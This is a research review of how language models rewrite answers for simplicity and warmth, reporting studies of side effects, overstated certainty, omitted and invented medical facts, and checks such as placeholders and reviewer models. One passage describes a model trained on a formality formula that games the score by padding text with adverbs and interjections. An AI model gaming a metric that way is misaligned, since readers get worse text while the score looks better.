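| Text | Content quality (16 to 80) | Understandability |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 44.5 | 83% |
| Rewritten articles | 43.5 to 48.5 | 87 to 100% |
| Direct answers, ordinary request | 47.5 to 57.0 | 92 to 100% |
| Direct answers, strict simplicity | 40.5 to 46.5 | 92 to 100% |

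Rewriting made the articles easier to understand without a clear loss of quality, and two of the models raised quality significantly. The strict request for simplicity lowered the quality of direct answers from all six models, and Qwen's quality score fell from 57.0 to 40.5. The request had no measurable effect on understandability, which was already near the maximum.

This seems to support writing a full answer first and simplifying it afterwards, but Liu and colleagues didn't have each model simplify its own full answer, which would be the obvious next test. Each model's rewrites also scored lower for quality than its own direct answers to the ordinary request, because the rewriter had to work from a mediocre article.

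Rewriting also made the models sound more alike. They differed significantly on all nine of the study's linguistic measures when they wrote their own leaflets from the ordinary request, but on only six when they rewrote the articles. The differences in noun precision, clarity and the amount of distracting material were no longer significant. Some of this is expected because all six models rewrote the same 20 articles, and a sample this small can miss real differences. Still, a team may notice less change in style after switching rewriters than after switching the model that writes the original answers. The rewrites also used a narrower vocabulary than the originals, which is probably good for these readers but might make a chatbot's answers monotonous.

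### Asking for one change moves other things

A rewriter told to change one property of a text tends to change others as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, using human-written news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. Their instructions combined changes, such as making a text longer and more formal with less varied language, and added "slightly" or "much" to say how large the change should be.

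They scored each text on four properties that software can calculate: reading grade, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, so that a difference of 0.1 in reading difficulty is about one school grade. A text then becomes a point in space, and a request becomes a move from the source, s, to a target, t. The rewrite ends up at some other point, r. Chang and colleagues split the remaining error, t − r, into two parts:

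miscalibration = size of the error along the requested direction / distance from s to t

side effects = size of the error at right angles to that direction / distance from s to r

Suppose a user wants a text's difficulty reduced from 0.8 to 0.4, or roughly from grade 11 to grade 7, with its formality unchanged at 0.5. The rewrite scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.2 for formality, so it is nearly as simple as the user wanted but much more casual. Difficulty fell by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, which gives a miscalibration of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Formality fell by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same. The total change from the original to the rewrite has a length of 0.42 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.3²), so the side effects are 0.3 / 0.42, or 0.71.

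A side-effect score of 0.71 is about normal. When each model produced a single rewrite, the best one, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Size made little difference to side effects.

When the instruction asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 also made the text more formal. Its total error was higher when a request moved the two properties in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal text, than when both had to move in the same direction (0.535 compared with 0.404). A clinic that wants simple but formal letters is asking for the more difficult combination.

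Adding an instruction not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. With the small Llama model, replacing that instruction with specific editing advice reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, so the instruction may have made the model change too little. It applied to the text as a whole, so this result isn't a reason to drop a rule about preserving facts. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. The best of four rewrites from the small model had a lower error than a single rewrite from GPT-4.1, though generating more than four reduced the error only slowly.

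#### What reinforcement learning fixed

Chang and colleagues also trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting close to the target reading difficulty and formality. Average miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294. An exact copy of the source would score 1, so the model had done little better than copying before this training. The training also eliminated exact copies, which the model had returned for 13% of requests.

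Average side effects didn't improve, at 0.147 before training and 0.160 after. After training, requests that move the two properties in opposite directions no longer caused more side effects than requests that move them together, which the researchers cite as progress. The gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier requests, those that move the properties together. For the harder requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

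In one of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked to make a text less formal and changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The text became much more informal, but its reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Added filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the grade by 3.9 under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, while slightly shorter words lowered it by 1.2. The example isn't typical, because the researchers chose it for how heavily the model had changed the wording.

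Training a model on a formula can make its writing worse. The formality score, for example, counts parts of speech, and adverbs and interjections lower it. A model trained to lower this score learned to add many of both, which produced sentences that few people would choose to read.

#### Making a summary "more emotional"

A request about tone can undo an earlier gain in clarity. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarize each of 275 scientific abstracts about cancer treatments at grade 6 on SMOG, a readability formula based on the number of long words. The summaries had a median grade of 8.2, compared with 13.1 for the published plain-language summaries written by people. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to rewrite its own summaries to be "more emotional".

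The median grade rose to 11.4, which cancelled about two thirds of the improvement. The score for emotional tone, based on the balance of positive and negative words, rose from 54.8 to 63.9, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other scores from the same software changed more clearly, in a direction close to the opposite of what a worried patient might want. The language became more confident and authoritative (from 67 to 80 out of 100) and less personal (from 51 to 38).

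No readers rated these summaries, so they may have felt warmer than the word counts suggest. The instruction was also poorly suited to a rewriting pass, because "emotional" doesn't mean kind. The summaries did draw the same kind of conclusion as the abstracts about whether each treatment worked and how firm the evidence was.

### Professional editing of model-written prose

The best evidence here that readers prefer an edited version of a model's writing comes from fiction and essays. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers could change whatever they thought needed it, and labelled each of their 8,035 edits with one of seven problems. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation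 (18%) and clichés (17%).

The models had been told to avoid clichés and ornamental language when they wrote the paragraphs, but the paragraphs still received hundreds of edits for these faults. This suggests that even when the original prompt asks for good style, many faults remain to be fixed in a second pass.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then automated the editing. They gave models a few examples of the writers' edits and had the models find problem passages before rewriting them. The models found these passages fairly well, matching the writers' choices with a precision of up to 0.46, compared with 0.57 between writers who edited the same paragraphs. This is more encouraging than the earlier result on literary translation, where the edits mostly didn't target the weak passages. Finding problems before rewriting may help a model leave good sentences alone.

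The experts ranked the writers' edits first, the automatic edits second and the unedited paragraphs last. This supports the idea of a second pass, but the judges were experienced writers reading literary prose, not anxious users looking for a calm answer.

Unlike a rewriter, the writers were also free to change the meaning of the text. Excluding deletions, about 30% of their edits did so, by a rough similarity measure whose cutoff the researchers admit was somewhat arbitrary. In one case, a writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with a statement that a woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. Adding such a detail is good editing in a short story, but in an answer to a medical or legal question it would be fabrication. Some of the experts' preference for edited text may therefore come from added content, so a rewriting pass that has to preserve every fact shouldn't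 be expected to bring the full benefit.

### Which instructions work, and by how much

The most dependable instruction for lowering reading level named a school grade. It lowered the models' own eye-care leaflets by one to four grades. A team is still likely to miss its target, since requests for grade 6 produced averages of 8.3 to 11.2 for the leaflets and a median of 8.2 for the cancer summaries. Software can calculate the grade of each rewrite and request another attempt if it is too high, but neither group of researchers tried this. Every attempt would need a check for lost content.

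The instruction "Use simple language" has less predictable effects. On the German pages, it made one chatbot's output 13 points easier and another's 2 points harder. On the newborn-care articles, it reliably improved the output of all six newer models, according to the nurses who rated the articles. The difference could be due to better models, a clearer description of the reader, or a different measure of success.

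There is less evidence about tone. Instructions that describe how to treat the reader seem to work better than those that just ask for more feeling. In the medical study, a classifier labelled many more answers as caring when the prompt asked for a supportive tone, and telling Aligner to prioritize empathy improved its results on the empathy test. Asking GPT-4 to be "more emotional" had no clear effect on emotional tone. These results come from different models and measures, so they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much warmer an answer will become.

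A team that wants warm, simple answers should ask for both qualities in the same instruction and measure both in the result. If it uses separate passes, it should recheck the reading grade after the last one, because rewriting for warmth later can reintroduce long words.

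## What rewrites drop, add and overstate

A model asked to change only the wording of a text often changes its content too. It makes uncertain claims sound firmer, leaves facts out, adds new ones, and sometimes reverses what the text said. How often this happens varies widely with the model, the instruction and the kind of text. People wrote most of the drafts in the research below, so the rates for model-written drafts could be higher or lower.

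### Claims that sound too certain

A radiologist reporting on a chest X-ray noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and gave the lung disease COPD as one possible explanation. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report, it attributed the space to COPD without qualification. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had merely suggested.

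Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, use this example to introduce certainty distortion, a change in how sure a text sounds after rewriting that should have preserved its meaning. If c stands for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, then:

change in certainty = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive result means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than the original. Turning "may cause" into "causes" counts as a distortion even if the stronger claim is true.

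Older classifiers score each text by itself and gave nearly everything a high score, so they did little to distinguish fairly certain texts from very certain ones. Belem and colleagues instead had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the original and the rewrite side by side, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B". The model first described what made each text sound certain or uncertain, then chose from five options running from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Because a model may favor whichever text comes first, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. If the two runs picked the same text but differed on how clear the difference was, the researchers kept the weaker verdict. If the runs picked opposite texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

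To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. People agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25). The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge therefore matches the average view at least as well as one person does, but the correlation is still modest. The judge is better suited to estimating how often rewrites overstate their drafts, over hundreds of examples, than to deciding whether a particular rewrite does.

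#### Rates by task and model

The researchers gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which they had chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". The models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*, and paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for a patient. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that sounded even slightly more or less certain than the original.

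| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The task in the last column is the closest to a rewriting pass, and it has some of the lowest rates. Four of the five models distorted certainty less when they simplified a radiology sentence than when they paraphrased it. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model has fewer familiar phrasings to reuse for a sentence about one particular patient than for a general scientific claim. That could explain the difference between the two subjects, but not why simplifying went better than paraphrasing. Nobody in this experiment asked the models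 for warmth or reassurance, which might make a model sound surer than its draft.

News style produced the highest rates. Claude and Gemini tended to write like science journalists, with openings like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered", which removed the hedges. Journalists also do this, but less often. Their reports of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 23.9% of the time, although they may have had other information and aims.

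Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty almost equally often on science, but made three increases for every decrease on radiology. Llama 3.3 70B was also balanced on science, but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology.

Cautious sentences have more room to become confident than confident ones do, so the choice of sentences could cause some imbalance. To test this, the researchers compared equal numbers of very cautious and very confident originals. On science, four of the five models made 50 to 75% of the cautious sentences more certain but made only 20 to 50% of the confident ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the already confident sentences.

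#### Larger models and safer settings

Larger models didn't reliably do better. On news rewriting, the error rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46.1%, slightly worse than the nano version. However, GPT-5.4 understated findings more often than it overstated them (31% against 15.1%). On radiology paraphrases, Opus was hardly better than Haiku (27.4% against 29.1%), and the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%.

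Developers may use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, to make output more predictable. In this experiment, it increased certainty distortion for all five models, by 9 to 20%, and most of the additional changes were overstatements. An instruction to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

The cause is still unclear. Shorter rewrites often lose hedges, but length didn't fully account for the effect. A model's belief in a finding had almost no correlation with the change it made, so models weren't mainly strengthening claims they believed. Training on human preferences may contribute, because people tend to favor confident answers, but the researchers didn't test this.

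Rates per sentence were much lower when models rewrote whole documents. Between 2 and 5% of the sentences in complete radiology findings changed in certainty, as did 15 to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts. The radiology figure is probably low partly because most sentences in a full report contain no hedge to lose, whereas half of the single sentences had been chosen because they contained one. Belem and colleagues haven't validated the whole-document version of their judge against human judgments, so these figures are preliminary. Even at 3% per sentence, a ten-sentence answer would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one change, if errors in different sentences were independent.

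### Missing facts

GPT-3.5 kept about 80% of the key messages when it simplified health information in a study by Ayre, Mac and colleagues, *New Frontiers in Health Literacy* (2023). They first listed the key messages in 26 extracts from health websites, an average of 6.5 per extract. They then gave the model each extract three times with the instruction "rewrite the text for people with low literacy". A member of the public and a researcher checked which key messages appeared in the rewrites.

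The rewrites kept 79.8% of the messages on average and 20% in the worst case. The prompt didn't ask the model to keep everything, and the rewrites averaged 229 words, down from 420, so much of the loss probably came from summarizing. Easy texts lost as many messages as hard ones, and short texts as many as long ones, so a team couldn't have used a draft's difficulty or length to tell which rewrites needed checking.

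More recent models don't necessarily keep more of the original facts. In the study of physicians' replies to prostate cancer patients, Luo and colleagues identified 934 medical facts in the replies and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each one remained after a model edited the reply for empathy. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B kept 78 to 80% of the facts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked its own rewrites too, kept 91.5%.

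The automatic check was too strict. Two researchers looked at the 191 facts that it had marked as missing from Llama's edits and found that only 139 were missing. The edits expressed the others in different words. Llama therefore dropped about 15% of the facts instead of 20%, assuming there were no missing facts that the check failed to mark.

#### Omissions in drug instructions

Hospital nurses in the UK use the Injectable Medicines Guide to prepare and give injections, so a missing line can lead directly to an error. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) asked GPT-4 to make 20 of the guide's entries clearer without changing their content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist found a clinically relevant omission in 30 of the rewritten subsections (20%). Some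 omissions were of everything in a subsection, such as the advice on extravasation (a drug leaking out of the vein), while others were of one detail, such as the information about one of several doses.

All three pharmacists noticed the same omission in only 8 of the 30 subsections. Each pharmacist found omissions in 11.8% of subsections on average, so a service with one reviewer would have missed many of the problems the group caught.

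The prompts required a semantic similarity score above 0.9 before GPT-4 could proceed, even though it can't calculate one. The researchers hoped that naming a number would make the requirement more explicit. When they measured similarity themselves with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, the 20 entries scored between 0.88 and 0.96. The entry for amiodarone, a heart drug, was among those with the most errors, yet it scored 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.94 for the paracetamol entry, in which no pharmacist found any error.

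Despite all this, the entries became only slightly easier to read. They improved by 0.3 of a grade on one readability formula, and their Flesch-Kincaid grade hardly changed. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well do better on both counts.

#### Readers may prefer the shorter version

In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) compared simplifications of 64 German reports by Gemma 3 27B, an open model, with those by two physicians. The reports were on older patients, most of whom had problems with walking or falls. Older people without medical training gave the model's versions 17.3 out of 20 on average and the physicians' versions 15.0, but two experts each rated the physicians' versions as more complete.

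The model's versions were about 40% shorter (1,523 characters on average, compared with 2,510). Longer texts generally got higher scores for completeness, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the texts' length from the effect of who wrote them. High ratings from patients can't rule out omissions, yet many evaluations rely on such ratings. The main outcomes in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, were ratings from patients, the public and clinicians, along with readability scores.

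*Large language models in patient education* (Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team led by Zaretsky used GPT-4 to rewrite hospital discharge summaries for patients, lowering their average reading grade from 11.0 to 6.2. But experts raised safety concerns in 18% of their reviews, citing missing or invented information.

Omissions seem to be the main risk when a model shortens or simplifies text. The pharmacists in Jones and colleagues' study found omissions four times as often as additions, which appeared in 5% of subsections. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records also reported missing information more often than invented information.

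### Invented facts

The edits for empathy added more facts than they removed. The physicians' replies contained 934 medical facts, and the edited versions contained 1,194 to 1,429, depending on the model. The original replies didn't support 21 to 25% of the facts in the three smaller models' edits and 9.5% of those in Gemini's. These counts exclude expressions of sympathy. One edit told the patient that a seat with more cushioning could help, which the physician hadn't mentioned.

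Two urologists reviewed Llama's 163 edits without seeing the automatic results and flagged 32 of them. In 13, the model suggested a follow-up that the physician hadn't asked for, which could worry the patient and waste appointments. Another 11 contained speculation or factual errors, four gave false reassurance or caused needless fear, and four offered unrelated advice.

Asking for more empathy increased the number of additions. Luo and colleagues tried three versions of the instruction on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

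| Requested tone | Facts in the edit that the reply supports | Average number of facts in the edit for each fact in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Empathic" | 91% | 1.45 |
| "High Empathic" | 80% | 2.24 |
| "Extreme Empathic" | 78% | 2.41 |

The warmer edits kept about the same share of the original facts but added more material that the physician hadn't written. A rewriter told to be as warm as possible is therefore likely to invent more than one given a modest request, at least with this model.

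The models also added material to short drafts. When Mistral edited the shortest replies, the originals supported only 65% of the facts in its edits, compared with 88% for the longest. For Gemini, the figure stayed between 90 and 95% at every length. Chatbots usually write longer replies than busy physicians do, so many of their drafts would avoid this problem, but a one-line answer might not.

#### Details the genre calls for

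Models can also invent details because the kind of text they are writing usually contains them. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 cases from medical exam questions in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one preoccupied with money and work and the other with family and tradition. Twelve small and medium-sized open models then answered the exam questions, and all were less accurate when the case was in a patient's voice.

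As a remedy, the researchers had each model restate the patient's story as a clinical case description and then answer from the description alone. This rewrites the model's input, whereas a rewriting pass changes its answer. The researchers told the model to keep every symptom and number and add nothing. Even so, 34% of the descriptions gave an age in digits that the story didn't contain, and the typical error was eight years. About half of the stories had no age in digits, so the models usually added one when it was missing.

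Among the stories about money and work, 29% of the descriptions contained an invented vital sign, lab result or dose, compared with 19% for the stories about family and tradition. Phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. The rate of invention varied widely by model, from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B.

Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Rewriting still raised accuracy on patients' stories by 3.9 points among the 11 models that could follow the procedure, because the clinical wording helped more than the invented details hurt. The one-point drop may not apply to rewriting a model's answers, where a person reads the result and may notice that an age is wrong.

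The tendency behind it may carry over, though. A clinical case description nearly always opens with the patient's age, so a model writing one supplies an age if none was given. Warm messages also have standard contents, such as an invitation to get in touch or a promise that things will improve. A model may add these in the same way, which would fit the urologists' finding that unrequested follow-up was the most common error.

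Strong systems can also occasionally make large errors. In the shared research task described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), the most fluent systems were generally very accurate, but a few rewrites contained large, convincing inventions, even though the systems were rewriting one line at a time. In a small test of simplified heart-scan reports, *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* records a single invention, a claim that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker.

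#### When an addition is useful

People add material as well. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports unsupported content in 40.6% of plain-language summaries by human experts, compared with 9.6% of scientific summaries by models. The two sets came from different collections and had different readers, so the figures don't show that models are more faithful than people. The human figure is probably higher because the experts added background for readers who needed it.

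Rewriting for clarity can also add facts to the draft, such as an explanation that a stent is a small tube. A check that counts every addition as an error will penalize that explanation as heavily as an invented dose. A team has to decide whether the rewriter may define terms. If so, the rewriter's instruction should limit additions to definitions.

### Changed meaning

Some rewrites keep every topic in the draft but change a claim about one of them. In the drug guidelines, GPT-4 changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "mg/mL", a concentration, to "mg", an amount. It also made a possible side effect sound probable and weakened a safety warning. At least one of Jones and colleagues' three pharmacists found a changed meaning in 18 subsections (12%). Only one pharmacist noticed it in 16 of them, and none were flagged by all three, so a one-word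 change is evidently easy to miss, even for an expert looking for errors.

A change of degree can matter as much. In one of the AI summaries of patients' records, a narrowed heart valve recorded as "moderate" became "severe", which could affect the decision to operate.

#### Essays and grammar corrections

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models could change a writer's argument even when told to correct only grammar. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received an expert's comments and revised the essay. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make the minimum necessary edits, correct the grammar,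 complete the essay, and expand its ideas.

One student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which is the opposite claim. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the reason contradicted the conclusion. It also overstated that conclusion by deleting "perhaps", and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

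Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but they give examples instead of a count. As less direct evidence, they found that the models' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Embeddings depend heavily on wording, so this could partly reflect a change of style. The expert's comments also make the result harder to interpret, because they could call for changes of content that the grammar instruction ruled out.

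Models changed style much more than the students did. When told to make minimal edits, models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students' revisions typically changed such counts by less than 5%. In general revisions, models also increased positive language by 37 to 54% and negative language by 24 to 38%. A model can therefore make a text more emotional and less personal even when its instructions don't mention tone.

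### Repeated rewriting

Errors can build up when a model rewrites its own rewrite. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for five rounds, and they compared each new version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain barely changed, so the errors didn't cancel out.

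On scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round, possibly because they had fewer hedges to remove. They contained 1.54 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 4.84 in the radiology sentences.

#### Twenty edits to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a test called DELEGATE-52 to measure what happens to documents over a long series of edits. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and wrote editing tasks in pairs, where the second task undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer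 for every task.

A program written for each field scores the result. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with those in the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for three of the strongest models at the time, and for GPT-5.4 on documents of different lengths.

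| Model and documents | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4, 1,000-token documents | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4, 10,000-token documents | 90.1 | 59.9 |

On average, the three models corrupted about 5% of the content after two edits and about 25% after 20. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly introduced errors into content they kept. These errors are harder to notice because nothing appears to be missing.

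#### Why one pass is milder

A rewriting pass edits each answer once, and most chatbot answers are far shorter than these documents. GPT-5.4 lost only 2.7 points after two edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 700 words). The main test also gave the models 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents they didn't need, and removing these improved the results. Its tasks were also harder, because splitting and merging files requires a model to reorganize a whole document, which Laban and colleagues found caused more damage than local changes.

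Changing an answer's tone is in one respect riskier than sorting a ledger, because the model has to reword warnings and conditions, whereas it can copy ledger entries exactly. DELEGATE-52 doesn't test this kind of rewording, and the results on certainty show that even one paraphrase of one sentence can be inaccurate.

About 80% of the total loss came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least 10 points in one pair of edits. After two edits, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 13.9% of GPT-5.4's had already had such a failure. If short answers follow the same pattern at a lower rate, most rewrites will be nearly intact and a few will be badly wrong.

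A service can unintentionally rewrite its own rewrite, for example when a user asks for a simpler version of an answer that the rewriter has already changed. The service can avoid this by keeping the original draft and sending it to the rewriter each time.

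## Catching bad rewrites before they are shown

A service can guard against these errors before, during and after the rewrite. Better instructions reduce the errors but don't eliminate them, and models that check rewrites miss many omissions, so the most dependable way to keep a dose or warning intact is to have a program copy it from the original answer.

### What instructions can do

Belem and colleagues tested whether extra instructions in the prompt would reduce certainty distortion. They used the scientific findings, where distortion was worst, and added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

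Together, the three constraints cut the share of distorted paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models, and the share of distorted news-style rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. With only the first two, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original fell slightly, from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the third, an explicit instruction about certainty, lowered it to 19.4% and made overstatements and understatements about equally common. Because these largely cancel out in an average, a team that tracked only the average change in certainty could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem, even though about 40% of rewrites were still distorted.

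Telling a model to edit sparingly can also help, at least with code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs and had models fix them. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a bug that needed a one-line change. Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt cut unnecessary editing by about a third, and the repaired programs passed their tests slightly more often. A tone rewriter has to change more than a bug fixer, so its instruction should be narrower, such as "leave any sentence that is already clear and kind". A broader instruction might make it change too little, as may have happened in Chang and colleagues' tests.

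### Protecting exact text

An instruction can also list what the rewriter must copy exactly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a prompt for replacing the real names on web pages with invented ones. It requires the model to keep every number, date, price, percentage, unit, link and phone number as written. A detector then checks the result, and its findings are sent back to the rewriter. The list would suit most rewriting passes, but the model could still copy an item incorrectly.

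Placeholders can keep a rewriter from changing figures. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a privacy system in which a program replaces names and phone numbers with numbered labels before the text goes to a model, and can restore them afterwards. When rewriting an answer, the program could replace "1,200 mg" with a label such as DOSE_1, so the rewriter couldn't turn it into 1,000 mg. The program would then check that each label appears exactly once before putting the dose back.

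The dose could still end up in the wrong sentence, or the words around it could change. In the earlier seizure example, protecting "two weeks" wouldn't have stopped the rewriter from dropping "at least". The label should therefore cover the whole phrase, including words like "up to" and "unless". For the most serious warnings, the program can keep the sentence from the rewriter and insert it unchanged afterward. The warning will then be as blunt or hard to understand as it was in the draft, so a team may want experts to write plain, kind versions of its most common warnings in advance.

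Giving a model editing tools is not a substitute for checking its rewrites. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the documents ended up about 6 points worse on average after 20 edits than without the tools. Tools let a model, in principle, change one passage without regenerating the rest, but the models mostly wrote files rather than running code that could have made precise changes.

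A rewriter also needs to leave good drafts alone. In the tests of *Reviser*, three general instruction-following models rewrote almost every text they received. The specialized editing model more often left good text unchanged, but it also left most texts nearly unchanged when the task was to paraphrase them. A team should therefore test a rewriter both on good drafts and on drafts that need work.

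### Checks a program can do

Some failures are easy to detect without a model. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) requested 92,000 rewrites of scientific abstracts from 23 model versions and discarded 47 outputs that were empty or cut off. Another 349 contained an opening such as "Here is a rewritten version:" or a closing remark such as a word count, which a program removed. At those rates, a service that rewrites 10,000 answers a day would have about 43 such failures.

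The same program can compare the numbers, units, names and links in the draft and the rewrite. It needs to treat "2" and "two" as equal, or it will reject good rewrites. It can't check whether a reworded warning means the same thing, so services use reviewer models, which are language models that compare the rewrite with the draft.

### What reviewer models miss

*Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (Jing, Fei and Lu, 2025) describes a process for rewriting training data and reviewing the rewrites. The data was for models that answer questions about images, and the researchers wanted the answers to match the style of the language model that would learn from them. That model rewrote about 361,000 answers, with permission to leave any of them unchanged. It then compared each rewrite with the original and rejected those that changed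 the meaning, added or lost information, or had the wrong style. The researchers kept the original answer wherever a rewrite was rejected.

The models rejected only 0.2 to 1.0% of the rewrites, probably because they were too lenient. They were small models from 2023 reviewing their own work, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. Nearly all the rewrites may have been good, but the people who checked a sample judged only its style.

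Studies with planted errors show more clearly what reviewers miss. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which lines had been removed from a document, given the original and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. Three models were also tested on finding inserted lines, where they scored at least 86, and almost 100 on poems. The researchers suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to focus on where text is missing. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when they marked each gap with a placeholder. Ordinary software could find these deletions by comparing the files, but that wouldn't work for a rewrite that changes most of the wording.

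Newer models have the same weakness in a more realistic task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on medical notes written from consultation transcripts. Each flawed note had a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, reviewers scored the flawed note below its clean version 79 to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50 to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict that also covered completeness didn't solve this, because the reviewers flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the error-free ones.

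Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. The reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version, which used several model calls, caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the perfect notes. Another, which used a single call at about a tenth of the cost, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both had trouble when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

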